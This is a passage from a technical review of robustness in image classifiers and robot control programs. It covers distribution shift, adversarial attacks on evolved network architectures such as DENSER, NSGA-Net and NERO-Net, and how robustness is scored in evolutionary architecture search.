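*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the correct answer, can be enough to produce such a reversal. The paper also proved a lower bound on a linear classifier's error on shifted data, under stated conditions. The reversal may happen because a model uses the nuisance features to memorise wrongly labelled training examples. This does little harm while those features stay within their usual range, but causes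 many errors once they change. Real data often contain some wrong labels, but the result doesn't show how common full reversals are in practice.

### Models trained on much larger data sets

Training on more varied data can make a model more accurate on shifted data than its accuracy on the original test set would predict. Miller and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet but not on any CIFAR-10 images. Their accuracy dropped on the re-collected CIFAR-10 set, but by less than that of networks trained on CIFAR-10. They also tested two versions of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web. Both did slightly better on the new images than their original accuracy would predict, but their advantage was smaller than that of the ImageNet networks.

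Further training on the task can remove this benefit. When Miller and colleagues adapted ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10, clean and shifted accuracy both rose, but the networks returned to the ordinary line. The same happened with satellite images, but networks adapted to wildlife photographs followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet may contain a wider range of camera angles than the wildlife data. This would help with new cameras but not with satellite images, which are always taken from above.

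Large-scale training can greatly improve accuracy on shifted data without making it predictable. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their experiment with 30 versions of BiT, an image network that Google had first trained on about 300 million images. The versions shared this initial training and differed only in the final stage. They averaged 46.2% accuracy on low-contrast images, compared with 9.1% for the ResNet-50 networks. Their clean accuracy was almost identical, but their accuracy on low-contrast images had a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points.

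These experiments are several years old, and it is harder to define a shift for newer models because their training data may already include images similar to the test set. Robotics provides more recent evidence. Many of the 17 programs in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* adapt large image-and-language models to robot control. The programs had success rates between 63.8% and 98.5% on the standard tasks. When changes were made before the robot started, their average rates were between 33.9% and 71.2%.

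The standard score partly predicted the ranking on the changed tasks. The rank correlation, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order. But there were large exceptions. FastWAM had the second-highest standard score, 97.8%, and fell to 55.9% on the changed tasks, while π₀.₅ fell from 93.3% to 66.7%. An average over many changes can also hide a nearly total failure on one of them. Under one change to how the robot carries out its movements, 15 of the 17 programs succeeded at most 5% of the time. The other two reached 71.7% and 86.7%, so the tasks were still possible.

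*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also describes programs that made the same grasping movement after the tester removed the target object or replaced the instruction with meaningless text. These examples suggest that some programs rely on familiar positions and routines, but they do not prove that memorisation causes the overall losses. The evaluation used only eight basic tasks, so the exact ranking may differ on other tasks.

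### Adversarial robustness and shift robustness

Training a model to resist small adversarial changes does not reliably prepare it for natural shifts. Recht and colleagues tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model on their new images, and it fell almost exactly on the line relating original accuracy to new accuracy for ordinary models, so its training brought no extra benefit under this shift. Adversarial training may also reduce accuracy on new images, because it usually lowers clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues reported clean accuracies of 87.3% with adversarial training and 95.2% without it, which correspond on the fitted line to about 75% and 88% on the new images.

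The two kinds of robustness are more closely related for noise and other slight disturbances, as Ford and colleagues found for Gaussian noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, a defence against L∞ attacks, made a network's answers much more stable under small changes such as slight movements and blur. Other researchers had already broken that defence with stronger attacks. A method can therefore make a model more stable under ordinary disturbances without protecting it from an attacker.

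A deployed model may also face an attack and a shift at the same time. For example, someone may alter a computer-generated picture so that a detector accepts it as real, and a website may then resize and compress it. This processing can damage the adversarial pattern, but an attacker can prepare for it. Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, simulated resizing, compression and screenshots, and used PGD to find changes that worked on average across random versions of this processing. They limited each change to 16/255 per colour value and to a strip where people often add captions, which covered 22% of the picture's height.

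One detector used CLIP to distinguish real photographs from computer-generated ones. Its AUC was 0.996 without an attack. AUC is the probability that the detector rates a random generated image as more likely to be fake than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The attack lowered the AUC to 0.705 and raised the share of generated images that passed as real from 5.5% to 78%. Applying a single pattern to many images was less effective, but still got 34.5% of them past the detector.

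The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. A second analysis of the same detector and strip position gives an AUC of 0.938 under attack, with 35.6% of generated images passing as real, compared with 78% in the main results. The main results also list an accuracy of 88.5%, but the paper describes a test set with equal numbers of real and generated images, where accuracy could be at most 61% if 78% of the generated images passed.

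Budhkar and colleagues also give no result for processed images without an attack, so their figures do not show how much of the damage came from the processing alone. To distinguish the two effects, a tester would have to measure accuracy on the same images in four conditions: unaltered, processed only, attacked only, and attacked then processed. If attack and processing together lower accuracy by more than the sum of the losses each causes alone, testing for attacks and shifts separately would underestimate the risk.

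## Attacks on evolved networks that were selected for accuracy

Several published neural networks came from evolutionary searches that never tested a candidate against an attack. When Valentim and colleagues attacked five of these networks in 2022, accuracy fell to 0% under the usual L∞ budget, as it did for a hand-designed network in the same test. One evolved network seemed to resist L2 attacks, but stronger attacks later removed nearly all of that resistance. It is harder to tell whether selection for accuracy makes networks more fragile, because the published networks also differ in their training.

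### What DENSER and NSGA-Net selected for

DENSER (Deep Evolutionary Network Structured Representation; Assunção, Lourenço and colleagues, 2018) evolves image classifiers built as a simple sequence of layers. It encodes each candidate at two levels. The outer level lists the layers in order, and the inner level gives each layer's settings, such as filter size. The user writes a grammar that defines which layers and settings the search may combine. Besides mutation, the search uses crossover, which exchanges layers between two parents.

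A network's fitness was its accuracy on 7,500 validation images after ten passes through the training data. Each of ten runs had a population of 100 networks and lasted 100 generations, so a run could score about 10,000 candidates. Assunção and colleagues then trained the winner of each run for 400 passes. They acknowledge that the short training during the search may favour networks that learn quickly. In the final training, a different learning schedule raised the ten winners' average test accuracy from 88.41% to 92.51% without changing their layouts.

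The DENSER paper calls its best network robust because the network, after retraining, also did well on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and a 100-class version of CIFAR. These results show that the layout suits other tasks, but not whether the network can withstand attacks.

*NSGA-Net* (Lu, Whalen and colleagues, 2018) minimises both classification error and the number of arithmetic operations needed to classify one image. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. For example, a network with 4% error and 500 million operations dominates one with 5% error and 600 million, but not one with 5% error and 300 million. The algorithm gives priority to networks that no other candidate dominates, so it ends with a range of compromises between accuracy and computation. A search trains 1,200 networks for 25 passes each over the training data.

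Lu and colleagues ran the search in two forms. The "macro" version designs three different blocks that together make up the network. The "micro" version designs small cells, which the developer then repeats to build a network of any size. They mention that susceptibility to attacks may be hard to control by repeating one block, but they did not measure it or select for it.

### Six networks under attack

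Valentim and colleagues attacked the best DENSER network, as well as one macro network (NSGA-M) and three micro networks (NSGA-mA, NSGA-mB and NSGA-mC) from NSGA-Net. For comparison, they also attacked WRN-28-10, a large hand-designed network. They used the published weights of all six networks and had full access to each. None had any defence. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. The table gives robust accuracy on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

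| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean accuracy | L∞, 1 step | L∞, 50 steps | L2, 1 step | L2, 50 steps from 10 random starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.48 | 94.78% | 28.85% | 0.00% | 47.61% | 0.08% |
| DENSER | 10.81 | 93.70% | 16.37% | 0.00% | 44.76% | 18.10% |
| NSGA-M | 3.37 | 96.27% | 35.08% | 0.00% | 48.51% | 0.00% |
| NSGA-mA | 1.97 | 97.57% | 52.09% | 0.00% | 61.34% | 0.11% |
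| NSGA-mB | 2.20 | 97.78% | 51.86% | 0.00% | 60.61% | 0.00% |
| NSGA-mC | 4.05 | 97.98% | 55.06% | 0.00% | 64.06% | 0.21% |

Under the one-step L∞ attack (FGSM), the networks ranked almost exactly as they did by clean accuracy. Only NSGA-mA and NSGA-mB changed places, and they differed by a quarter of a percentage point. Stronger attacks were needed to show that selecting for accuracy had not made the networks robust. Repeating the single step from ten random starting points cut NSGA-mC's accuracy from 55.06% to 26.92%. An attack with ten small steps left no network above 0.16%, and 50 steps brought all six to zero.

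Under the strongest L2 attack, DENSER has the highest accuracy at 18.10%, while the other five networks fall below 1%. DENSER was the least accurate of the six on unaltered images and under both one-step attacks.

The zeros in the L∞ column show that none of these networks withstands an ordinary attack at this budget. Because WRN-28-10 also scored zero, the results are not evidence that evolution produces more fragile networks than human designers do. Telling the six apart would require a test with a smaller budget.

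Even the one-step results are weak evidence about the layouts, because the developers trained the networks differently. WRN-28-10 was trained only on the original images. DENSER's training also used randomly shifted and mirrored copies, and NSGA-Net's added cutout to these, which hides a random patch of each image. The three micro networks had two further training aids, one of which switches off random connections. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap between 28.85% and 55.06%. Valentim and colleagues suggest retraining all the networks under the same conditions to find out.

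They also noticed that NSGA-mB was the weakest of the three micro networks under several attacks, although it has more weights than NSGA-mA. It is the only one without squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which adjust the strength of each channel of information. These blocks might improve robustness, but three networks whose accuracy under attack is near zero are very weak evidence for that.

Networks with the same robust accuracy can make different mistakes. Under the 50-step L∞ attack, DENSER mostly mistook animals for other animals and vehicles for other vehicles. WRN-28-10's errors were more scattered, and it labelled many images of all kinds as birds or cats. If confusing a truck with a cat is worse than confusing it with a car, DENSER's errors would do less harm. However, an attacker who wanted a particular wrong answer might be able to force it on either network.

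The attacks treat brightness as continuous, whereas image files usually store it as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Rounding the altered images to whole numbers changed the accuracies by less than 0.25 percentage points, so the attacks would still work if the images were saved as ordinary files.

### DENSER's apparent resistance to L2 attacks

The 18.10% looked doubtful from the start, because DENSER's accuracy kept falling as the L2 attack became stronger:

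| L2 attack | DENSER's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 44.76% |
| 10 steps | 30.76% |
| 50 steps | 24.13% |
| 100 steps | 21.76% |
| 50 steps from each of 10 random starts | 18.10% |

An attack that still improves with more steps and more starting points has not finished searching, by the standard checks for attack tests. The other five networks' accuracy had already fallen to about 3% or less after ten steps. DENSER was the easiest network to attack with one L2 step and by far the hardest with ten, which is an odd pattern for a truly robust network.

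In *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, the same group (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2024) ran the missing test, attacking the published DENSER network with three versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. The network's clean accuracy, averaged over ten random halves of the test set, was 93.68%, so these were almost certainly the same weights as in 2022. With the same L2 budget of 0.5 and 100 steps, each version reduced accuracy to below 0.45%. The earlier figure of 18.10% was therefore almost entirely due to a weak attack.

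The 2024 study does not establish why the earlier attack failed. One of the three successful versions maximised ordinary cross-entropy loss, so a new loss function was not essential. Auto-PGD also differs from the earlier attack in how it computes its steps and in its use of a network's raw scores. DENSER's last layer converts those scores to probabilities, so the team had to alter the network's definition before running the attack.

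The conversion to probabilities could explain the failure, since it can make a very confident network's gradient tiny. A gradient of exactly zero would have made L∞ attacks fail too, but they succeeded on every image. A tiny gradient would not hinder an L∞ attack, which uses only the sign of each number in the gradient. An L2 attack divides the gradient by its length, and programs commonly add a small constant to that length to avoid dividing by zero. If the constant is much larger than the gradient, each step barely changes the image. Neither study tested this conjecture, but running the 2022 attack on the raw scores would do so.

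In the 2024 study, Valentim and colleagues mainly wanted to find where in a network an attack takes effect. For each layer, they drew a two-dimensional map of its outputs using t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar outputs close together. They counted an altered image as unharmed at that layer if it lay closer to its original than any original from another class did. Under the L2 attack, the share of unharmed images in DENSER fell below 40% only at the last of its ten convolutional layers. In WRN-28-10, it stayed below 40% from the 23rd of 28 onward.

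Early layers of DENSER therefore seem to process altered images much as they process the originals, yet its final answers are just as wrong. The maps are approximate, because compressing a layer's output to two dimensions distorts distances.

### Preprocessing and the size of the budget

The preprocessing for the NSGA-Net networks subtracts each colour channel's average brightness and divides by the channel's standard deviation. Because that standard deviation is about a quarter on a scale from 0 to 1, the division makes every change to the image about four times larger. An L∞ budget of 8/255 measured after this step therefore allows each pixel value in the original image to change by only about 2/255.

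Valentim and colleagues measured the budget both ways for all five evolved networks:

| Network | L∞, 50 steps: original images | L∞, 50 steps: after preprocessing | Strongest L2 attack: original images | Strongest L2 attack: after preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DENSER | 0.00% | 0.00% | 18.10% | 18.10% |
| NSGA-M | 0.00% | 0.81% | 0.00% | 15.99% |
| NSGA-mA | 0.00% | 6.87% | 0.11% | 40.10% |
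| NSGA-mB | 0.00% | 3.86% | 0.00% | 35.38% |
| NSGA-mC | 0.00% | 6.96% | 0.21% | 40.05% |

DENSER's results stay the same because its preprocessing only subtracts an average and does not change the scale, so it drops from first to fourth in the L2 comparison, although no network has changed.

Valentim and colleagues warn that such preprocessing may harm robustness, and suggest letting evolution choose it. However, dividing pixel values by a quarter multiplies both the image and the attack by four, and a first layer with weights four times as large would compute the same result from the unscaled image. The gap between NSGA-mC's 0.21% and 40.05% therefore shows only the effect of a smaller attack budget. Testing whether normalisation itself weakens a network would require training the same layout with and without it and measuring both attack budgets on the original pixel scale.

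If evolution chooses the preprocessing, it is critical whether the fitness test applies the attack budget before or after that step. If the test applied it afterwards, a candidate that multiplied its inputs by 100 would face an attack 100 times weaker relative to the picture, and the search would reward this rescaling even though it made the network no more robust.

### Searched and hand-designed networks

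A broader comparison seems at first to show that automated search reduces robustness. In *On Adversarial Robustness*, Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) attacked well-known hand-designed networks and networks from several search methods. None of the networks had been adversarially trained. The search methods included NSGA-Net, the only evolutionary one, and DARTS, a widely used method that chooses connections by following gradients. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results for an L∞ budget of 8/255.

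| Network | Origin | Clean accuracy | FGSM, 1 step | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | hand-designed | 93.48% | 52.43% | 24.27% |
| DenseNet-169 | hand-designed | 94.74% | 53.53% | 26.21% |
| VGG-16 | hand-designed | 94.07% | 52.42% | 20.03% |
| DARTS | search | 97.03% | 58.53% | 7.09% |
| ProxylessNAS | search | 97.92% | 51.73% | 3.22% |
| NSGA-Net | evolutionary search | 96.94% | 66.08% | 11.10% |

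Most of the searched networks do better than the hand-designed ones under FGSM, but all of them do worse under PGD. Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude that hand-designed networks resist strong attacks better.

The PGD figures are surprisingly high for networks without defences. In the 2022 assessment, WRN-28-10 scored only 0.02% under ten steps with the same nominal budget and step size. Preprocessing may explain the difference. Under the 2022 ten-step attack, the three micro networks from NSGA-Net scored at most 0.16% when the budget was measured on the original images, and between 8.36% and 12.70% when it was measured after normalisation. The 11.10% that Devaguptapu and colleagues report for NSGA-Net falls within the second range, which suggests that they measured the budget after normalisation, although their main text does not specify this. If so, the attacks in their table had a budget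 of about 2/255 on the original images. The comparison between networks could still be fair if all of them used the same scaling, but it would concern much weaker attacks than the stated ones.

The training recipes differed here too, because the team used published weights where possible and otherwise trained each network until it matched its published accuracy. The searched networks were also two to four points more accurate on unaltered images, so the table does not separate the effect of search from the effect of higher clean accuracy.

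Devaguptapu and colleagues also tested larger images, unlike the 2022 assessment. On ImageNet, they counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes. Under PGD, EfficientNet-B4, an enlarged version of a network found by automated search, had the highest accuracy at 16.99%. DenseNet-169 kept 10.46%, ProxylessNAS 6.48% and the hand-designed ResNet-50 4.68%. On Flowers-102, which contains photographs of 102 kinds of flower, VGG-16 kept 27.59%, the DARTS network 19.29%, ResNet-18 11.23% and NSGA-Net 2.69%. The differences among hand-designed networks and among those found by search are so large that a network's origin is a poor guide to its robustness.

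Some of the ImageNet results also need careful interpretation. Auto-PGD is normally a stronger attack than PGD but appears much weaker there, with ResNet-18 keeping 21.65% accuracy under Auto-PGD and 2.41% under PGD. This is probably because Auto-PGD is designed only to displace the top answer, so the right class often remains among the top five.

Devaguptapu and colleagues also built networks from random cells in the set of designs that DARTS can choose from, and trained them in the standard way. These networks averaged 95.57% clean accuracy and 14.47% under PGD. The searched networks from the same set had about 97% clean accuracy and between 7.09% and 9.84% under PGD. Searching for accuracy may therefore have reduced robustness somewhat. But there were only four random networks, and their accuracy under PGD had a standard deviation of 4.70 points, so a few more could change the average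 considerably.

### Thousands of layouts with the same training

The most direct way to separate the effect of layout from that of training is to train every layout with the same recipe. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, tested all 6,466 distinct layouts in NAS-Bench-201, a public collection of small networks, each given the same 200 passes of ordinary training. They ran four attacks at several strengths and measured accuracy on corrupted images.

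Layout made a large difference. Among 408 networks with the same number of weights, average accuracy across the attacks and budgets ranged from about 20% to 40%. Some of the budgets were as small as 0.1/255, so these averages are weak evidence of resistance at 8/255. Most of the 20 best layouts had convolutions in sequence, and none had a convolution running directly from a cell's input to its output. Each layout was trained only once per data set, so random seeds probably explain some of the spread.

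Jung and colleagues then used the collection to simulate searches. Each method could look up the scores of at most 300 networks, and the team averaged the results over 100 runs. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under attacks with a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. The last row gives the collection's best score on each test, so its scores come from several different networks.

| Search method and selection score | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | Auto-PGD | Square Attack |
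|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, clean accuracy | 94.22% | 63.38% | 40.09% | 17.84% | 68.40% |
| Evolution, clean accuracy | 94.53% | 63.30% | 40.23% | 18.11% | 68.92% |
| Evolution, accuracy under FGSM | 93.77% | 68.82% | 47.99% | 22.59% | 69.20% |
| Best score on each test | 94.68% | 69.24% | 58.85% | 54.02% | 73.61% |

Evolution found slightly more accurate networks than random search, and their robustness was almost the same. In this range, selecting harder for clean accuracy had almost no effect on robustness. The experiment with random DARTS cells gave a different result, but those cells had not gone through any selection, whereas random search here still picks the most accurate of 300 networks.

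Selecting for clean accuracy missed more robust layouts. When evolution selected for accuracy under FGSM instead, accuracy under PGD rose by 7.8 points and clean accuracy fell by 0.8. Even so, these networks remained more than 30 points below the best available score under Auto-PGD. FGSM is fast enough to run on every candidate, but in this collection it was a poor substitute for a stronger attack.

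The searches selected networks by their accuracy on the test images, so those accuracy scores are slightly too high. A larger limitation is that ordinary training leaves all these networks with little resistance to attacks at realistic budgets, and the best layouts for ordinary training may not be the best for adversarial training. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) benchmarks the same 6,466 layouts after adversarial training, so researchers can check this. In *NERO-Net*, Valentim and colleagues kept ordinary training during the search but added robustness to the fitness function.

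## Putting robustness into the fitness function

Since 2019, researchers have added robustness to the fitness function by scoring candidates on ready-made adversarial examples, attacking every candidate, or predicting robustness from a network's layout. The resulting networks often do better than comparable ones under the attack used to guide the search. Under stronger attacks, the advantage has usually been small or hard to confirm, and in one case it reversed.

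### Ready-made adversarial examples

Kotyan and Vargas, in *Evolving Robust Neural Architectures to Defend from Adversarial Attacks*, saved time by preparing 2,812 adversarial CIFAR-10 images before the search began. They made them by attacking four other models, including an ordinary ResNet and an adversarially trained one. In 1,648 images, the attack could change at most ten pixels, each by any amount. In the other 1,164, it could change every pixel, but by at most ten brightness levels. The method relies on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one network to fool others.

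The network with the highest sum of clean and adversarial accuracy misclassified 18% of the clean test images and 42% of the adversarial ones. Kotyan and Vargas also used this sum as the score in two existing search methods, SMASH and DeepArchitect. SMASH's clean error rose from 4% to 23%, and its network still misclassified 82% of the adversarial images. DeepArchitect's clean error rose from 11% to 25%, and its network misclassified 75% of the adversarial images. Kotyan and Vargas blamed the narrow range of layouts these methods can build, and called their own network "inherently robust".

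Their evidence does not support that description. The 42% error rate comes from the same images that guided the search, and the paper reports no new attack on the finished network. A network with an unusual layout may classify these images correctly just because it differs from the four models the attacks targeted. A white-box attack on the network itself could still succeed on nearly every image.

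In *RoCo-NAS* (2021), Geraeinejad, Sinaei and colleagues used a larger set of 9,791 adversarial images, made by attacking four well-known hand-designed networks. About two thirds came from attacks on two of them, VGG-16 and the much older LeNet. They adapted NSGA-Net to minimise clean error, error on the adversarial images, and the number of arithmetic operations. For comparison, they ran the same search without the adversarial images.

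Each search produced a range of networks. The one with the fewest operations classified 82.15% of the adversarial images correctly when the search had used them, and 75.77% when it had not. But the networks from the robust search were up to eight times larger, so size could explain the difference. To control for this, Geraeinejad and colleagues compared two networks of about 3.2 million weights each. Under PGD, the network from the robust search was 56.56% accurate and the other 50.96%. Under the Carlini and Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, their accuracies were 33.78% and 26.55%.

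These attacks are at least different from the one used in the search, so this is better evidence than Kotyan and Vargas offered, but it still covers only one pair of networks. The PGD attack was also probably very weak, since RoCo-NAS describes its PGD test as a "weak variation" with a budget of 1, presumably one brightness level out of 255. An undefended network that keeps half its accuracy at that budget may lose the rest at 8/255.

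### Pareto selection and combined scores

Kotyan and Vargas added their two measures together, while Geraeinejad and colleagues kept theirs separate and used Pareto selection, which compares networks by dominance, as NSGA-Net does. The NSGA-II algorithm, which most of these searches use, gives the first rank to all networks that no other network dominates. It then finds the undominated networks among the rest, and repeats this until every network has a rank. It fills the next generation from the best ranks. If a rank has more networks than there are places left, it keeps those whose scores differ most from their neighbours', which preserves a range of trade-offs in the population.

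Suppose that three networks have the following scores:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 20% |
| Q | 85% | 33% |
| R | 80% | 50% |

None of P, Q and R dominates another, so Pareto selection can keep all three. A weighted sum a × clean accuracy + (1 − a) × robust accuracy ranks P first when a is above two thirds and R first when it is below. Q does not rank first for any value of a, because it lies below the straight line between P and R on a graph of the two accuracies. A developer who needs at least 85% clean accuracy and as much robustness as possible would want Q, but could not find it by adjusting a.

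Dong and colleagues point out that Pareto selection also lets the developer consider several compromises instead of fixing one in advance. The developer still has to choose one network, and someone who already knows exactly how much of one accuracy to trade for the other loses little by using a single score.

The method works less well with many measures. If two networks' scores are independent and never tie, the chance that the first dominates the second is 1/4 with two measures but 1/64 with six. Nearly every network then ends up in the top rank, so the ranking gives little basis for choosing between them. Scores under different attacks are usually correlated, which makes the effect milder in practice.

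Pareto selection can also preserve useless networks if it uses conditional robust accuracy. A network that gives every image the same label scores 100% on this measure, so no network with a lower score can dominate it. Measuring robust accuracy over all images avoids the problem.

### A random attack for each candidate

In *Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures against Multiple Types of Adversarial Attacks*, Liu and Jin (2021) looked for architectures robust to five attacks: FGSM, a version of FGSM with a random start, PGD, a similar iterative attack called BIM, and a black-box attack computed on another network. Their search has two objectives, clean error and error under one of these attacks, drawn at random for each new candidate. They thought that making each attack a separate objective would complicate the search unnecessarily, and running all five on every candidate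 would take too long.

Raw error rates would favour candidates that happened to draw an easy attack. Liu and Jin therefore tested 18 hand-designed networks first and recorded the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their error rates under each attack. A candidate's score is

(error rate − μ) / σ.

If the 18 networks average 60% error under an attack, with a standard deviation of 4 points, a candidate with 56% error scores −1. This makes scores from different attacks roughly comparable, but a candidate that is weak against only one of the five attacks has an 80% chance of not being tested against that attack.

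After the search, Liu and Jin gave all the selected networks the same short adversarial training. The four networks from the mixed-attack search averaged 38.0% accuracy under seven-step PGD. Three networks from a search that used only FGSM averaged 37.7%, and the single network from a search on clean accuracy scored 37.0%. Differences this small could easily come from random variation in training.

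The BIM results also indicate that the attack was probably much weaker than intended, and about a fifth of the candidates received their robustness score from it. One network kept 73.79% accuracy under BIM but only 40.24% under FGSM, although BIM takes seven steps and FGSM takes one. PGD reduced the same network's accuracy to 37.72%, although its stated budget, step size and number of steps matched BIM's and the two attacks differed mainly in the starting point.

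In a longer test, Liu and Jin trained their best network for 200 passes and reported 59.42% accuracy under FGSM and 58.41% under 50-step PGD. A hand-designed ResNet with the same training scored 55.50% and 48.43% on the same attacks. If the result is correct, the searched network is ten points more accurate under PGD. But strong attacks usually lower accuracy much more than FGSM does, even for adversarially trained networks, and here the difference was only one point. This could be a sign of gradient masking, and the published tests did not include AutoAttack, which might have exposed it.

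### Predicting robustness

The 2021 search had to train all 1,500 candidates. Liu, Cheng and Jin (2022), in *Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures*, avoided this with a supernet, a large network that contains every possible candidate. They trained the supernet once against seven-step PGD, which took about two days. Each candidate then used the supernet's weights and needed no training of its own until the end.

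To save more time, the search tested each candidate on only 2,000 of the 10,000 validation images and used FGSM instead of seven-step PGD. Switching attacks alone made the test about eight times faster. Liu and colleagues added a third objective, the candidate's average error as estimated by a predictor, a small model that takes a description of the candidate's layout. They trained the predictor on 200 layouts scored on all 10,000 validation images, and added ten more after every 20 generations.

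Every version of the search ran for at most three days. A version that scored every candidate on all the validation images got through only a few generations and found poorer networks. A version that used only the 2,000 images found four undominated networks, while the full method found eight with each of two types of predictor. The extra objective therefore helped the search, at least in the one comparison reported.

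The benefit in the finished networks was modest. All the networks in this table received adversarial training from scratch.

| CIFAR-10 network | Weights (millions) | Clean accuracy | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, hand-designed | 11.17 | 83.9% | 54.5% | 51.5% |
| MSRobNet-1560, from an earlier search | 5.30 | 84.8% | 56.2% | 52.9% |
| Most accurate of Liu and colleagues' networks | 5.60 | 86.0% | 55.4% | 51.6% |
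| Another of their networks | 5.42 | 85.6% | 56.2% | 52.6% |

The searched networks are half the size of ResNet-18 and slightly more accurate on clean images, but they need more arithmetic per image. Under the strongest attack, they are more accurate than ResNet-18 by about 0.1 to 1.1 points.

In one much better result, a network from this search kept 66.3% accuracy under 100-step PGD on SVHN, a collection of house numbers, compared with 48.8% for ResNet-18. But its accuracy was 85.7% after 7 steps and 73.7% after 20, so running the attack beyond 100 steps might lower it further. The other five networks from the same search scored between 52.8% and 61.2%.

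Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025) use a predictor for all the robustness scores in the *ProARD* search. They trained a supernet containing more than 10¹⁹ smaller networks, then measured 2,000 of these on clean images and under 20-step PGD. The predictor, trained on these results, estimated robust accuracy for 300 other networks with a typical error of 0.72 percentage points. NSGA-II could then compare candidates with almost no computation while keeping each candidate's number of operations below a set limit.

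The best network based on ResNet-50 scored 87.0% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 54.2% under 20-step PGD. An ordinary ResNet-50, trained to imitate a larger robust network, scored 86.0% and 52.6%. On CIFAR-100, the searched network's clean accuracy was 4.8 points higher than the ordinary network's, but its accuracy under PGD was 0.6 points lower. The main benefit was the saving in computing time. Mousavi and colleagues estimated that, for 50 devices with different computing limits, their method needs one sixtieth of the time it takes to train a network separately for each device.

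A predictor also copies the faults of the attack that supplied its training data. If 20-step PGD fails on one type of layout because of gradient masking, the predictor will rate that type as robust, and the search will select it. Mousavi and colleagues tested their final networks only with FGSM and 20-step PGD, and neither attack could reveal such a mistake.

### How NERO-Net scores a candidate

In NERO-Net, Valentim and colleagues attack every candidate network directly. They give candidates only ordinary training, to learn how much robustness comes from the architecture itself. The search extends the method behind DENSER, with one parent and four offspring per generation. It starts from the macro network of NSGA-Net, which had shown some resistance to one-step attacks.

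The search begins with a warm-up in which fitness is clean accuracy alone. When the population's average accuracy reaches 80%, the search switches permanently to a score that includes robustness. This delay keeps it from selecting for robustness among networks that cannot yet classify ordinary images. The warm-up was usually short because the starting layout was already good, but in one of the five runs it lasted until generation 29.

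The search then attacks each correctly classified image with FGSM at a budget of 8/255. Valentim and colleagues acknowledge that this one-step attack overestimates robustness. They chose it partly for speed and partly because a stronger attack would reduce the scores of nearly all undefended candidates to zero, leaving no basis for selecting among them.

The second reason is more convincing than the first, because the attacks add little compute to training. A candidate that trained for the full 30 minutes typically passed over its 43,000 training images about 50 times, which comes to about 2.2 million image computations. FGSM on 3,500 images adds less than 0.2% to that, and 20-step PGD would add only about 3%. Another way to keep differences between candidates would be to run PGD with a smaller perturbation budget, such as 1/255. Jung and colleagues' measurements suggest this could work,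 since ordinarily trained networks still differed considerably under PGD at that strength.

**The score.** Let C be clean accuracy and A conditional robust accuracy under FGSM. The fitness is

F_β = (1 + β²)CA / (C + β²A),

with β = 4. This is a weighted harmonic mean, in which clean accuracy has a weight of 16/17 and A a weight of 1/17. The best candidate had C = 0.8749 and A = 0.3325, so its fitness was

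17 × 0.8749 × 0.3325 / (0.8749 + 16 × 0.3325) = 4.945 / 6.195 = 0.7983.

A harmonic mean is low whenever either part is close to zero. A candidate with 80% clean accuracy has a fitness of 0.80 during the warm-up, but only 0.425 after the switch if it keeps 5% of its correct answers under attack. Valentim and colleagues observed such a drop in their runs. As A rises, clean accuracy has more influence on the score. For the best candidate, one more point of clean accuracy raised the score about as much as 2.3 more points of A.

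The score can therefore rank a much less robust network higher. With C = 0.95 and A = 0.20, it is 3.23/4.15 = 0.778. With C = 0.80 and A = 0.50, it is 6.80/8.80 = 0.773, although robust accuracy over all images is 0.80 × 0.50 = 40% for this second network and only 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% for the first. The large β causes this ranking. Lowering β below about 3.9 reverses the order, whereas replacing the conditional accuracy A with the 19% and 40% does not. Someone who cares mostly about clean accuracy may want this ranking, but the developer should choose it deliberately.

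In early trials, the search sometimes fell into a "robustness trap", settling on networks that gave almost every image the same label. With C = 0.10 and A close to 1, such a network has a fitness of only 0.106, but this is still higher than the fitness of a network with 80% clean accuracy and an A below 0.7%. The trap is therefore most dangerous when the rest of the population has almost no resistance, as would happen with a stronger attack. Valentim and colleagues now penalise a candidate without running the attack if it assigns more than 90% of images to one class or if its training error becomes infinite or undefined.

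Each run makes its own random split of the CIFAR-10 training images, so when Valentim and colleagues picked the best candidate from all five runs, they were comparing scores from different images.

### What NERO-Net found

The best candidates of the last generations averaged about 80% clean accuracy, and their conditional robust accuracy under FGSM was more than 18 points higher than in the first generations after the switch. Small changes in layout affected robustness much less predictably than clean accuracy, which probably makes robustness harder to evolve.

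Valentim and colleagues then retrained the overall winner and the NSGA-Net network from scratch, ten times each, on all 50,000 training images. The table gives average conditional robust accuracy on the test images, except in the rows for clean accuracy. The budgets were 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2.

| Training | Test | NSGA-Net | NERO-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean accuracy | 95.55% | 93.47% |
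| Ordinary | L∞, FGSM | 39.73% | 47.88% |
| Ordinary | L∞, PGD with 20 steps | 0.00% | 0.13% |
| Ordinary | L2, PGD with 20 steps | 0.28% | 8.69% |
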